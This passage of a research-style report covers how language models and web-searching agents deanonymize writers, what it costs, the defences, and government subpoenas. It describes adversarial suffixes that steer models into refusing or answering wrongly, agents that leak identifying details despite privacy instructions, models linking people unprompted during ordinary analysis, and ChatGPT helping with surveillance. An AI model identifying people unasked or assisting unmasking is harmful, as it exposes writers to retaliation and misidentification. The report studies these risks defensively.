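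A correct name can still lead to the wrong person. Given Wikipedia biographies with the names removed, GPT-4 matched part of the person's name in at least one of five guesses 71% of the time. The scoring was generous, since "Max Orwell" would have counted as a match for George Orwell. Nyffenegger and colleagues warn that a first name and surname may not identify a little-known person if they are common, as Simon and Schmid are in Switzerland, and they checked the promising matches by hand.

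### What a wrong name costs

Even a correct identification can do serious harm. Desai and colleagues mention retaliation against reviewers by authors whose papers they rejected, and harassment of people who post under pseudonyms. Nyffenegger and colleagues list extortion, unfair treatment by insurers and public defamation as risks for people in court cases. They also cite at least 18 name-change requests in Switzerland over a decade, all made after someone had identified a convict.

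A person wrongly named can suffer the same harm for something they didn't write, and may find it hard to clear themselves. Suppose quietheron accuses a contractor of faking electrical safety tests, and the contractor's search returns another electrician who has never visited the forum. This electrician also works on schools and belongs to a fishing club. Those facts led the method to the wrong person, and they also seem to confirm the match. The surest way to correct the mistake is for quietheron to come forward, which would end quietheron's anonymity. If the contractor stops offering the electrician work without giving a reason, the electrician may never learn why.

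Fable 5.2 refused the plain question for 77 of the 500 Reddit comments, and 68 of those refusals cited the harm of naming the wrong person.

A searcher may have little reason to care that most of the names are wrong. When one target in 10,000 has a match, the hypothetical linking method returns 1,051 names, of which 50 are right. A newspaper couldn't responsibly publish any of them without further evidence, but a scammer could write to all 1,051 people at almost no cost.

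## What can writers, publishers of data and platforms do to reduce the risk?

Most defences work mainly against one of the three tasks. Removing revealing details makes attribute inference and account linking harder, while disguising a writer's style helps against authorship attribution. Limits on bulk access to posts slow down attempts to link thousands of accounts. All of these defences leave some risk, and most have drawbacks for the text or the community.

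### Why deleting names is not enough

People usually anonymize a text with a program that blanks out names, addresses, phone numbers and other standard identifiers. Such a program misses other kinds of clues. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Reddit user who mentions walking over to see the "left shark thing" after final exams. The comment names no place, but the "left shark" was a dancer in the halftime show of the 2015 Super Bowl, so the writer was in Glendale, Arizona.

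Staab and colleagues used Microsoft's commercial tool, Azure Language Service, to mask the comments in 426 profiles from their 2023 Reddit test. GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the labelled attributes from the original comments and 66.3% from the masked ones.

Removing only some of the clues may not help at all. Suppose someone writes that they were nine when the first iPhone came out and are now 25. A program that deletes one of these statements would get half marks on older tests for finding half of the revealing passages, but anyone could still work out the writer's age from the other statement. Staab and colleagues therefore judge a defence by whether a strong model can still infer the attribute.

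### Guess, rewrite, repeat

Their own method, adversarial anonymization, uses a model's skill at inference to protect the writer:

1. A model reads the text, guesses the attributes the writer wants to hide and explains each guess.
2. A second model, which can be another copy of the first, rewrites the passages behind those guesses.
3. The first model guesses again, seeing only the new version.
4. The loop ends when the model can no longer infer the attributes, or after a fixed number of rounds.

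Take another invented post by quietheron:

> Waited forty minutes for the 14 tram after rewiring a school all day, so this morning's pike didn't go in the oven till nine.

The post contains no personal name or address. In the first round, the model picks out the tram line, the rewiring and the pike. The second model makes all three vaguer:

> Waited ages for the tram after a day's work at a school, so the fish I caught this morning didn't go in the oven till nine.

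The model can still tell that the writer fishes and lives somewhere with trams, so the next rewrite removes those clues too:

> Got home late from work, so the fish didn't go in the oven till nine.

This version reveals very little about quietheron, but it omits both the tram complaint and the kind of fish, which matters more to readers of a cookery forum.

On the Reddit profiles, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. When Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 anonymize the text repeatedly without the guesses, the text was less protected after five rounds than after two rounds of the full method.

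Rewriting was best at hiding precise facts. GPT-4 identified the writer's city in 24.6% of cases after Azure's masking but in only 1.3% after three rounds of rewriting, though it still got the country right 46.1% of the time. Each round cost less than 3.5 cents per comment.

Fifty people also rated the results on a set of synthetic texts. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the rewritten texts 0.93 for usability in an online conversation, compared with 0.37 for Azure's. Their rating for preserved meaning fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three, so the texts lost some of their meaning as they became more private.

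GPT-4 guided the rewriting and judged its success in these tests, and a stronger model might find clues that GPT-4 missed. Some guesses will also still be correct after rewriting because they rely on what is true of most people. For example, a model will guess that someone who writes about their favorite lipstick is a woman, even after every mention of their sex is removed.

A writer can use the method without sending private text to an AI company. Llama 3.1 70B, which people can run on their own hardware, came close to GPT-4's results. The writer should give the model the whole posting history, because the tests used whole profiles and a model given one post at a time can't detect what the posts reveal together.

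### Keeping what the writer needs

Quietheron's post is about cooking a pike, so the word "pike" should probably stay. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes IntentAnony, a method that tries to keep the details a text needs for its purpose. A model first identifies that purpose, such as sharing information or expressing feelings. It then lists the clues that support each possible inference and uses the purpose to set a limit on how much the text may reveal about each attribute. Finally, it removes the clues the purpose doesn't need or makes them vaguer. Quietheron's post might become "Got home late from work, so the pike didn't go in the oven till nine."

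Shen and colleagues compared IntentAnony with older methods on SynthPAI and on a set of Reddit-style questions and answers. Their text quality score combines readability, preserved meaning, absence of invented facts, and overlap with the original wording.

| Method | Attributes inferred, Reddit-style set | Text quality | Attributes inferred, SynthPAI | Text quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 1.00 | 60.7% | 1.00 |
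| Azure masking | 41.1% | 0.83 | 49.9% | 0.81 |
| Ordinary paraphrasing | 61.4% | 0.63 | 57.9% | 0.53 |
| Adversarial anonymization | 36.5% | 0.79 | 33.4% | 0.72 |
| IntentAnony | 35.3% | 0.92 | 41.0% | 0.92 |

IntentAnony kept more of the text on both datasets, but on SynthPAI it gave less protection than adversarial anonymization. Part of the quality score measures overlap with the original, so it favours methods that change few words. Ordinary paraphrasing gave almost no protection against attribute inference, because it changes the wording but keeps the facts.

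IntentAnony protects some attributes much better than others. On the Reddit-style set, it cut the share of correct inferences about location from 59.3% to 9.8%, but the share for income stayed at about 74%. The method also depends on judging the writer's purpose correctly, and the models' judgments only partly matched those of human annotators. It can't hide a revealing detail that the purpose requires, such as the name of the city in a question about that city's parking rules.

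### Making the model decline

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines rewriting with another defense. The rewriting step finds the words that contribute most to a guess about the author by using a small model's attention scores, which indicate which words the model is using. The rewriting model then receives those words and a step-by-step account of how an attacker might reason.

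When GPT-3.5 rewrote a set of synthetic comments, this method lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 71.2% to 28.4%, while adversarial anonymization lowered it to 39.1%. When GPT-4o did the rewriting, the new method lost its advantage on that set (26.7%, against 25.7% for adversarial anonymization) but still did better on SynthPAI. Its finer targeting also reduced text quality somewhat. With GPT-3.5, the new method scored 81 out of 100 for quality and adversarial anonymization scored 92. With GPT-4o, the scores were 87 and 88.

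The second part adds a short string to the end of the post to make a model refuse to infer anything from it. A program finds the string by trial and error, replacing pieces at random and keeping the changes that make the model's reply more likely to start with "I", followed by a word such as "cannot" or "apologize". Even without any rewriting, the string cut the accuracy of one version of Llama 2 from 53.7% to 1.7%. An attacker who guessed at random after each refusal would still be right about 14% of the time.

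One model, Qwen2.5, tended to answer even after starting to refuse. For that model, Yan and colleagues searched for strings that steered it towards a wrong answer, and these strings lowered its accuracy from 57.5% to 10.3%.

This defence has the lowest figures of any described here against attribute inference, but it is also the easiest to get around. An attacker who notices the string can delete it before asking the question, which restores the original post. The search for the string also needs the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words, so Yan and colleagues used it only on models they could run themselves, not on GPT or Gemini.

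### Defences against an agent that searches the web

Hiding someone's age and city may not stop an agent that can look up their project. Wen and Li used AgentDoxx, their set of 822 synthetic interviews, to measure how well defences work against such an agent.

The researchers started with people who had answered questions from the public on Reddit under their own identities and had linked to pages about themselves. A model extracted facts from those pages. GPT-5.4 Mini then used the facts to write an interview with each person about using AI at work, with eight questions modelled on Anthropic's published interviews. The researchers instructed it to hint at direct identifiers without stating them. Two other models checked the transcripts for mistakes and for exposed identities, people reviewed the ones they flagged, and the researchers removed all personal names. When 30 volunteers tried to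 tell these interviews from real ones, they were right 49.3% of the time, no better than chance.

The agents could make up to ten web searches per transcript, and the researchers hid any results from the Reddit forum where the people had introduced themselves. Success depended on the model and how long it reasoned. GPT-5 Mini identified 24.8% of the people at its lowest reasoning setting and 38.7% at a high one. GPT-5.6 Terra identified 38.9% with no reasoning and 48.1% at its highest setting. The five best set-ups included two models that anyone can download, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, so a data publisher can't rely on AI companies to block requests to identify people.

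The hardest step for the agents was finding the right page. Once the person's name appeared in a search result, the agents identified them 91.2% of the time, but even the best set-up found the name for only 53.3% of the transcripts. A defence therefore has to remove the details that lead a search to the right page. Professors were the easiest to identify and actors the hardest, probably because a research field and a list of publications point to one person, while a film has a large cast.

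Wen and Li tested defences on 143 transcripts in which at least one of 12 set-ups had already identified the person, so the starting figures are higher than for the full set. With web search, GPT-4.1 Mini (released April 2025) identified 42.0% of these people, compared with 95.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra (released July 2026). Part of that gap may be due to size, since GPT-4.1 Mini was a smaller model in its generation.

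| Change to the transcript | Characters changed | Identified, average of 12 set-ups | Identified by the best set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Mask names of people, places and organizations | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Mask names, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Paraphrase the revealing passages | 0.91% | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Delete the revealing passages | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
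| Replace personal details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

To find the revealing passages, the researchers had a model study what the attacking agents searched for and which parts of the transcript prompted those searches. They then trained a small model to mark similar passages in new transcripts. Deleting the marked passages worked much better than masking names, because a job, a project and a span of years can identify someone even without a name.

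False details worked about as well on average and changed fewer characters. They prevented every set-up from identifying the person in 44 of the 143 transcripts, but at least one set-up still succeeded on each of the other 99. Sometimes the true detail also appeared elsewhere in the interview. Some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and kept the right name because the other details fitted. False details also make the interviews less useful for research and may point to an uninvolved person.

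In a sixth test, the agents received instructions to protect privacy, and the transcripts were left unchanged. These instructions lowered the average to 21.6%, but a writer or data publisher cannot control what instructions an attacker gives.

None of the text changes removed the risk, because an interview about someone's work has to describe the work, and that description can identify them. Even a perfect defence against web search would not protect people whom a model can recognize from memory.

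Li and colleagues designed AURA to defend against the same kind of attacker. It masks revealing passages, fills the gaps with new wording, and chooses among several versions by testing each for privacy and usefulness. Web-searching agents identified fewer people from real interviews edited by AURA than from those edited by any other method tested, excluding methods that add random changes to obtain a mathematical privacy guarantee. When AURA and an earlier language-model anonymizer edited the same parts of the text, AURA kept 6.4 percentage points more of the useful content at a similar level of privacy.

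### Disguising a writer's style

A writer who wants to avoid authorship attribution also has to change the style of the text. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) distinguishes ordinary paraphrasing, which may preserve an author's style, from authorship obfuscation, which rewrites a text to make its author harder to identify.

Desai and colleagues tested obfuscation on texts from their study of authorship. Gemini 4 Argon rewrote each text twice, following instructions to make the style less identifiable but keep the content and meaning. Claude Opus 5.5 and Argon then tried to name the authors. The table gives the percentage they named correctly, averaged over the two rewrites.

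| Texts | Opus 5.5, original | Opus 5.5, rewritten | Argon, original | Argon, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews | 41.2 | 15.6 | 40.7 | 14.9 |
| Published reviews | 20.8 | 14.8 | 23.5 | 15.2 |
| Reddit comments | 16.8 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Stories | 20.1 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 15.8 |
| Research papers | 34.7 | 31.4 | 31.7 | 25.0 |

Rewriting prevented more than 60% of the correct identifications for private reviews, but only about 10% for research papers when Opus 5.5 was the attacker. A paper describes a specific project in detail, and the rewrite has to keep that description. Rewriting also gave limited protection to famous writers. Of 34 stories by writers very familiar to Opus 5.5, the model correctly attributed 32 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards. The researchers didn't test the rewrites on Fable 5.2, the strongest model in their study, so these results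 may overstate the protection available now.

Disguising style does less against account linking because, as Wang and Luo found, paraphrasing leaves the clues from content almost intact.

Rewriting text with a model may also make it look machine-written. In another part of their study, Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 documents in which a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written, rewritten or polished the prose. Fable 5.2 recognized the prose as AI-written in 81% of them. A reviewer or student who uses a model only to hide their identity could therefore be accused of letting it do the work.

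### Deleting old posts

Deleting old posts does not remove whatever an existing model has learned about their writer. That information is spread across the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, which training adjusts but deleting a post does not. The model can still recognize the person's style and interests in new writing. Even if a developer withdrew a downloadable model, copies would remain on other people's computers.

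Deletion can still help against the other two tasks. A web-searching agent can't read a page that no longer exists, and a linking method has less text to compare. Future models may also learn less about the writer. This assumes that nobody kept a copy, but several large public collections of Reddit comments already circulate.

### What platforms can restrict

A platform can limit how quickly programs can request users' posts, block automated scraping and restrict bulk downloads. These measures help most against large-scale account linking, which needs a pool of candidate accounts. Someone limited to 500 accounts a day would need about six months to collect as many as the 89,000 in the Hacker News experiment. They could speed this up by using many connections, or start from an existing archive.

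The same limits do little to protect a person whom an investigator has already singled out. The investigator can read that person's posts by hand and give them to an agent, and the agents in AgentDoxx needed no more than ten searches per person. A model that names an author from memory needs no access to the platform.

Restrictions also make open communities less useful. If a forum hides old discussions from search engines and outsiders, people with the same problem can't find the answers, and volunteers can't preserve the discussions if the site closes. Researchers lose material they use to study online life, including the risk of deanonymization. Anyone who already has a copy of the data can still use it. A narrower measure would keep individual posts public but let users hide their full posting history from strangers. Building a profile would then take longer, though a determined searcher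 could still collect the posts one by one.

### Publishing interviews and other personal text

Unlike a forum user, someone who plans to publish interviews can test the material before anyone else sees it. They can have an agent try to identify the participants, then edit the passages it relied on and run the test again. AgentDoxx suggests starting with the first answer, where people describe their jobs. That answer contained almost half of the personal facts in the synthetic interviews, and when agents identified people in Anthropic's real interviews, their searches often drew on the opening exchange. But cutting the answer would leave readers unsure whose working life the interview describes.

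The safest option is to withhold the text and publish only totals and averages, but then other researchers can't check the work or use the interviews to answer new questions. As a compromise, Wen and Li are keeping the AgentDoxx transcripts and list of names private, and they plan to offer a service through which researchers can test models under supervision. This preserves some of the data's value, but outsiders have to rely on the people who control access.

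A release that passes a deanonymization test today may not stay safe as models improve. If a publisher had tested the 143 AgentDoxx transcripts with GPT-4.1 Mini, more than half would have seemed safe, but 15 months later GPT-5.6 Terra identified nearly all of the people. A publisher who controls access can repeat the test with each new model and withdraw transcripts that fail, but can't recall copies already downloaded.

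## Does one request now do what used to take many steps?

A language model can do most of the steps an investigator would need to identify quietheron by hand. The number of steps one request can cover depends on how the searcher uses the model.

| Route | Who gathers the material | Where aggregation happens | What the request says | What someone who sees only that request can know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
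| A reply from text alone | The developer, for training, or the user, who pastes in posts | In training, or in the pasted text | Who wrote this? How old is the writer? | The question, but not whose text it is or why the user is asking |
| One instruction to a web-searching agent | Mostly the agent, starting from some posts | Inside the run | Find out who this is | The goal, but not what the agent will find and combine |
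| A pipeline of many calls | The searcher's own program | In that program, between calls | Summarize these posts. Which profile is most similar? | One ordinary-looking task, but not the other calls |
| A by-product of ordinary analysis | The user, for another purpose | In the agent's work on the task | Do customers who write reviews spend more? | An analysis with no sign that it will identify anyone |

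### A reply from text alone

When a model names the author of a pasted text without searching, the user supplies only that text. The developer had already collected the writer's columns, papers or comments, along with those of millions of other people, and training condensed them into the model's weights.

The main evidence for this is that models recognize writers they rate as familiar and almost never recognize others. Desai and colleagues also searched Dolma, a public collection of training text, and counted how often each ICML reviewer's name appeared near the name of a major machine learning conference. This count had a correlation of 0.31 with how often Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the reviewer's writing, compared with 0.13 for the reviewer's number of published papers and 0.11 for citations. A correlation of 0.31 is modest, but Dolma is only a stand-in for Anthropic's own training data.

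In attribute inference, a user who pastes in two years of quietheron's posts has already collected the evidence, and the model combines the clues about the tram, the trade and the television programme in one reply. In the 2023 Reddit test, people took about 13 minutes on average to read and label a profile, so the request replaces a short, skilled job rather than a long investigation.

A request to identify a text's author has a clear purpose, but it doesn't reveal the user's relationship to the text. Kelsey Piper pasted in her own unpublished column to see whether a model would identify her, and someone trying to unmask a critic could paste in a paragraph of the same length and ask the same question.

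### One instruction to an agent

In Wen and Li's tests, the agent wrote its own search queries, read up to 15 results for each, and chose whether to search again or answer. The user gave one instruction and got one reply. The steps in between were much like an investigator's, but no person had to choose them.

A single agent run can recognize a person from memory and then confirm the name with a web search. The downloadable model Kimi K3 correctly identified 184 people whose names it had put into a query before any search result could have supplied them. In 166 of these cases, the name was in its first query. When Wen and Li removed web search, Kimi K3 still identified 81% of these people, but only 25% of those whose names it had previously found by searching.

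An agent's reply may leave out identifying information that the agent found. Wen and Li told agents to protect privacy and not to identify anyone, and the agents gave no name in 989 of 1,716 runs. In 37% of those 989 runs, the searches had returned the person's name. One agent sent eight queries, two containing the real name, received eight pages that named the person, and then returned an empty answer. Other agents withheld the name but described the person's job and institutions in enough detail for a reader to search for the person.

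Ko and colleagues had agents repeat the Netflix and AOL identifications to test how much expertise an agent can replace. For Netflix, they replaced the 2008 formula with plain-language instructions to compare films, ratings and dates. The agents could open files and run code but couldn't search the web. The table shows the share of subscribers each method identified from a pool of 1,000.

| Ratings known | Classical method, 14-day limit | Classical method, 21-day limit | GPT-5 agent | Claude 4.5 agent |
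|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7% | 97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |

The limit is the largest difference in dates that the classical method tolerates. The 21-day limit is the fairer comparison because the researchers had shifted the dates by up to that much. Even at that limit, GPT-5 did considerably better than the classical method when given two ratings. Claude 4.5's score with two ratings varied widely across the three samples of subscribers, and the model often left several candidates unresolved. The agents showed that plain instructions can replace a specialized method, but on a pool about 480 times smaller than the original dataset.

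The AOL task was more like an investigation. The agent had one person's search history and no list of candidates. It drew up a rough profile of the person's job, area and interests, then searched professional directories, institutions' websites and archived pages. In one case, the search history pointed to a specialized profession, some local institutions and a particular kind of venue. Many people matched each clue, but public records showed only one who matched them all. The agent identified other searchers from a business's web domain or the unusual title of a creative project.

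The agent's ten matches can't be fairly compared with the one match two reporters made in 2006, because the reporters stopped when they had their story. Unlike the reporters, Ko and colleagues didn't confirm the names with the people themselves.

The researchers could confirm one further identification. They gave a web-searching agent 30 ChatGPT conversations from logs kept within their own group, with names, email addresses and file paths masked. The logs came from at most 12 people. The agent correctly named one of them by combining hints about location, research topic, publications and career dates across the conversations. Most of the other conversations only narrowed the search to a broad group.

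### A pipeline of many calls

A linking pipeline splits the work across several calls, so no single call contains all of it. In the four-stage search for quietheron's page, a program on the searcher's own computer would make each call, store and aggregate the results, and decide what to ask next.

Most of the calls are as harmless as they look. In the experiment by Lermen and colleagues that matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, summarizing everyone took about 90,000 calls, assuming one per person. Choosing and checking the matches took at most about 2,000 more. A call picked at random would almost certainly be a request to summarize somebody's posts. The comparison calls reveal more because they contain two profiles and a question about whether they match, but a company removing duplicate customer records might send similar requests.

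A user can also identify someone without asking about a person. Li framed the request as a literature search, having an agent look for the interviewed scientists' publications, and the authors' names came with the paper. Li also got similar results by typing requests into ordinary chat services, without writing code.

Wen and Li tested whether splitting up the task reduces the number of matches, running two methods on all 1,250 of Anthropic's published interviews. The direct method asked an agent to identify the speaker. The split-up method worked out what kinds of public record someone in that profession would have, extracted matching details from the transcript, and searched for works that fitted. After repeated runs to weed out unstable answers, the direct method had 42 matches and the split-up method had 27, about a third fewer. The two methods had 26 matches in common. The comparison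 is rough, because the split-up method initially used a different model and only 199 transcripts reached its search step.

Someone could also ask a model to write a profiling program instead of sending it anyone's posts. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT gave usable help in response to 33 of 55 direct prompts about surveillance. ChatGPT treated requests for profiling methods and monitoring code as routine technical questions. A request for code doesn't have to mention a particular person, and the program can then use a model the searcher has downloaded.

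### Identification that nobody asked for

An agent can also identify someone while doing an ordinary analysis. To measure how often this happens, Ko and colleagues built a test called InferLink. Each test case has two tables of ten records, one for identified people, such as customers with account numbers, and one for anonymous people. Exactly one person appears in both. The researchers generated the data, so the people are fictional.

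Each record lists nine attributes, five of which appear in both tables. Three of these five are common, and two are rare enough to single out the person who appears in both tables. The ordinary analysis needs the other four attributes, which appear in only one table.

Suppose a shop has a file of purchases by named customers and a log of anonymous product reviews. Both list each person's region, favourite product category, membership level, number of refunds and number of gift cards bought. Several people share the same region, category and membership level, but only one named customer and only one anonymous reviewer have 11 refunds and seven gift cards. Anyone who compares the two can see that this customer wrote those reviews.

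Ko and colleagues made 20 pairs of tables with clues from personal traits and habits, 20 with clues from times and places, such as when someone starts work or enters a restricted area, and 20 with a mixture. They then used each pair with three different requests:

- **Ordinary analysis:** for example, find out whether customers who write more reviews spend more over time.
- **Open search:** find anyone who appears in both tables.
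- **Named target:** find the anonymous record of one particular customer.

This produced 180 test cases. Because the data stayed the same, differences between the three sets of results come from the wording of the request. The researchers counted a case as linked if the agent identified the shared person at any point in the conversation. Picking one row at random from each table would match the shared person once in 100 tries.

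| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Open search | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Named target | 72% | 85% | 98% |

These figures are averages over the three kinds of clue. Without being asked to identify anyone, Claude 4.5 linked the shared person in 70–80% of cases, depending on the clues. GPT-5 did so in 0–25% and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, in 25–50%. GPT-5 found the person in 85% of cases when asked, so its low rate wasn't due to lack of ability.

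The design encourages linking because Ko and colleagues kept only scenarios in which the analysis needed both tables, and lining up rows is a natural way to combine tables. But an agent could usually do the analysis without singling anyone out. GPT-5 completed 87% of the ordinary analyses despite linking the person in only 13%. Claude 4.5 completed 97%, perhaps because matching the records helped a little or because it was better at the analysis.

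InferLink shows that unrequested identification can happen, but not how often it happens in real offices. Each combination of clue and request had only 20 cases, so Claude 4.5's 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 92%. The tables were tiny and included rare attributes to make one person stand out. Among 100,000 real customers, dozens might have 11 refunds, and Ko and colleagues left such near-duplicates for later work. All three models date from 2025. Newer models are probably better at spotting the match, but they may mention it more or less often.

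The consequences could still be serious for someone in the shared row. An employee at a shop that promised its reviewers anonymity might ask about spending and learn which customer wrote the harshest complaint. The employee didn't ask who wrote it and may not have known that the two tables overlapped.

### What would a million accounts cost?

Each run of Lermen and colleagues' web-searching agent cost $1–4, so running it on one million accounts would cost $1–4 million. Li's attempts on the interview transcripts cost less than $0.50 each and took about four minutes. A million such attempts would cost under $500,000 and take about three days if run 1,000 at a time.

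Lermen and colleagues estimate that a dedicated human investigator could need hours per target, but they didn't time anyone. For an hourly rate, Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, put an FBI agent's pay and benefits at about $50 an hour, assuming 2,600 working hours a year. Those figures give the following costs:

| Method | Cost per target | Cost of one million targets | Investigators needed for a year |
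|---|---|---|---|
| Agent run | $1–4 | $1–4 million | – |
| One hour of human work | $50 | $50 million | 385 |
| Three hours | $150 | $150 million | 1,154 |
| Eight hours | $400 | $400 million | 3,077 |

A large organization could pay either bill, but few could find 1,000 skilled investigators for a job like this. Bankston and Soltani argue that such costs themselves protect privacy. Their rule of thumb, proposed for police tracking of people's movements, is that a new method removes this protection if it is at least ten times cheaper than the old one. The agent meets that threshold even if each run costs $4 and replaces only one hour of human work.

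A correct name can cost much more than an attempt, because many attempts may fail. Lermen and colleagues' agent was right in 226 of 338 runs on Hacker News users, who were unusually easy to identify, so each correct name cost about $1.50–6. If it could identify only one account in 100, each correct name would cost $100–400. A human investigator would also fail on most of those accounts, and each failure would cost much more.

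European Union law requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share anonymized search data with rival search engines. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset*, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) tried to identify people in a sample of this data. They picked 98,501 people who had taken part in conferences, sports events and similar activities, built profiles of them from public sources, and looked for their searches in the sample. Google checked the suspected matches and confirmed them for about 93 people, or 0.094% of the targets.

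Each confirmed match took an average of three hours of human work and cost €105, not counting Google's checks or the use of its Gemini model. Across all 98,501 targets, the human work totaled only about 280 hours, or ten seconds per target. The low success rate suggests that the data gave substantial protection against this kind of search, but d'Entremont and colleagues conclude that the cost wouldn't realistically deter an attacker.

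Desai and colleagues paid $27 per 1,000 documents to have GPT-6.1 Sol judge whether a person or an AI had written them, using a prompt very similar to the one for naming authors. At that price, asking Sol who wrote each of a million texts would cost about $27,000, although it names far fewer authors than Fable 5.2.

A pipeline costs most at the start, because it has to summarize every candidate in the pool before it can find anyone. GPT-4 processed the short profiles in the 2023 Reddit test for about four cents each. At that price, a pool of 89,000 would cost roughly $3,500, and longer histories would cost more. Each target after that needs only a few calls. An agent is therefore probably cheaper for finding one person, and a pipeline for finding thousands on the same platform.

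These prices will probably fall. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues that cheaper models should eventually make it profitable to search email for secrets such as passwords, even if it isn't today. Wen and Li's results show one way prices can fall. GPT-5.6 Terra with no reasoning identified about as many people as the older GPT-5 Mini did at a high reasoning setting. It took 13 seconds and about 16,000 input tokens (words or parts of words) per person, compared with 127 seconds and about 147,000 tokens. The saving in money depends on each model's price per token.

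### How much has collapsed into one request?

A sceptic could say that very little has changed, because someone still has to collect the text and check the names, and a survey of a million people still takes at least a million requests.

The need to collect text beforehand is greatest for pipelines, because finding an unknown account among 89,000 requires the posts of all of them. The need is smaller for agents, which can gather material themselves. In an earlier test on X, a model with web access found and read a profile given only the username. One paragraph may be enough to identify a writer the model learned about in training.

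The number of requests is a poor measure of effort because a short program can send a million of them. Practical obscurity depended on skilled investigators being scarce. Surveying a million accounts now takes money and access to a model, but a skilled person no longer has to make a separate decision about each account.

Checking the answers still takes work. Ko and colleagues, Li, and Lermen and colleagues all examined their agents' answers by hand, and the last two rejected some of them. Wen and Li partly automated this step by repeating the search. The direct method had named a person for 72 interviews, but only 42 kept the same name consistently enough to pass. Rerunning those 72 interviews up to four times each would add less than a quarter to the cost of searching all 1,250. However, a model can make the same mistake every time, so a searcher who needs to be right still has to look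 at the evidence.

Lermen and colleagues argue that models make investigation cheaper but don't find anything a skilled investigator would miss. That is plausible for agents and pipelines, which mostly use clues a person could follow. It is less plausible for recognition from memory, because no investigator has read enough to name the writers of more than half of the ICML reviews without writing samples or a list of suspects.

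One request can replace the whole search when the author is well known, because the model's developer has already collected their writing. If the author is little known, a single reply can combine the clues in the pasted text, but it usually gives a profile rather than a name.

An agent can investigate one person in response to one instruction. The result is often incomplete and sometimes wrong, so a careful searcher will run the agent more than once. Investigating a whole population still takes at least one run per person.

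Pipelines still need thousands of model calls, a large collection of posts and a program to coordinate the calls, but they now cost much less and require far less human judgment.

In ordinary analysis, a model can identify someone without being asked to, which matters more than the number of steps. This is the only one of the four changes that may surprise the user as much as the person identified. It is also the least certain, because the evidence comes mainly from small artificial tables and 2025 models.

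## What changes when the one asking is a government?

A private searcher who wants the real name of the forum user quietheron has to work from the posts. A government can also order the forum to hand over the email address and connection records behind the account, which usually identify a person far more reliably than a model's guess. But such an order involves the forum, quietheron often learns of it, and a judge may review it. A government can avoid involving any of them by having a model read the public posts instead.

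### Subpoenas and the right to speak anonymously

A subpoena is a formal demand for records or testimony. In a typical American case, investigators send one to the platform for the internet addresses an account has connected from, then another to the internet provider to ask which customer was using one of those addresses.

The US Constitution gives anonymous speakers some protection. Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on anonymous campaign literature, partly because unpopular speakers may need anonymity to avoid retaliation. The ruling limits a state's power to make speakers name themselves, but it doesn't clearly stop an official from reading a leaflet and working out who wrote it.

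Judges later had to decide when someone could force a website to reveal a user. One influential test comes from *Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001), in which a New Jersey software company wanted to unmask a critic on a Yahoo message board. Under that test, a plaintiff must try to notify the user, allow time for a reply, quote the exact statements it objects to, and produce evidence for each part of its claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case and the need for the name against the user's right to anonymity. Dendrite lost because it couldn't show that the posts had harmed it.

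The Dendrite test applies to private lawsuits, and courts in several other states use versions of it. Criminal investigators can face a lower bar. In 2017, a federal appeals court made the job-review site Glassdoor identify anonymous reviewers to a grand jury, because nothing suggested that the investigation was in bad faith.

### The subpoenas over immigration enforcement

In February 2026, the *New York Times* reported that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had sent technology companies hundreds of subpoenas about anonymous accounts. The accounts had criticized Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations, or tracked its agents. According to Military.com's *DHS Collecting Big Tech Users' Personal Data, Issuing Subpoenas For ICE-Related Criticism* (2026), the companies corroborated the reports.

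These were administrative subpoenas, which an agency can issue without a judge's approval. IBTimes UK's *DHS Sends Subpoenas to Google, Meta, Reddit, and Discord to Identify Americans* explains that if a company refuses, the agency must drop the demand or ask a court to enforce it. Google, Meta and Reddit complied with some of them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, traces the department's authority to a 1930 customs law that lets officials demand records to calculate import duties.

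Bloomberg reported five cases in which the department withdrew its subpoenas after the owners of anonymous Instagram accounts went to court. A withdrawal protects the user for the moment but leaves no ruling on whether the demand was lawful. In one case described by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project in *DHS uses administrative subpoenas to obtain personal data from critics*, the user told the court he had no assurance that the government wouldn't investigate him later for the same activity.

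The Justice Department has also subpoenaed Reddit and X as part of criminal investigations, seeking the names, addresses and banking details of at least two critics of immigration enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE's Tactics* (2026). The users learned of the demands from the platforms and hired lawyers to contest them.

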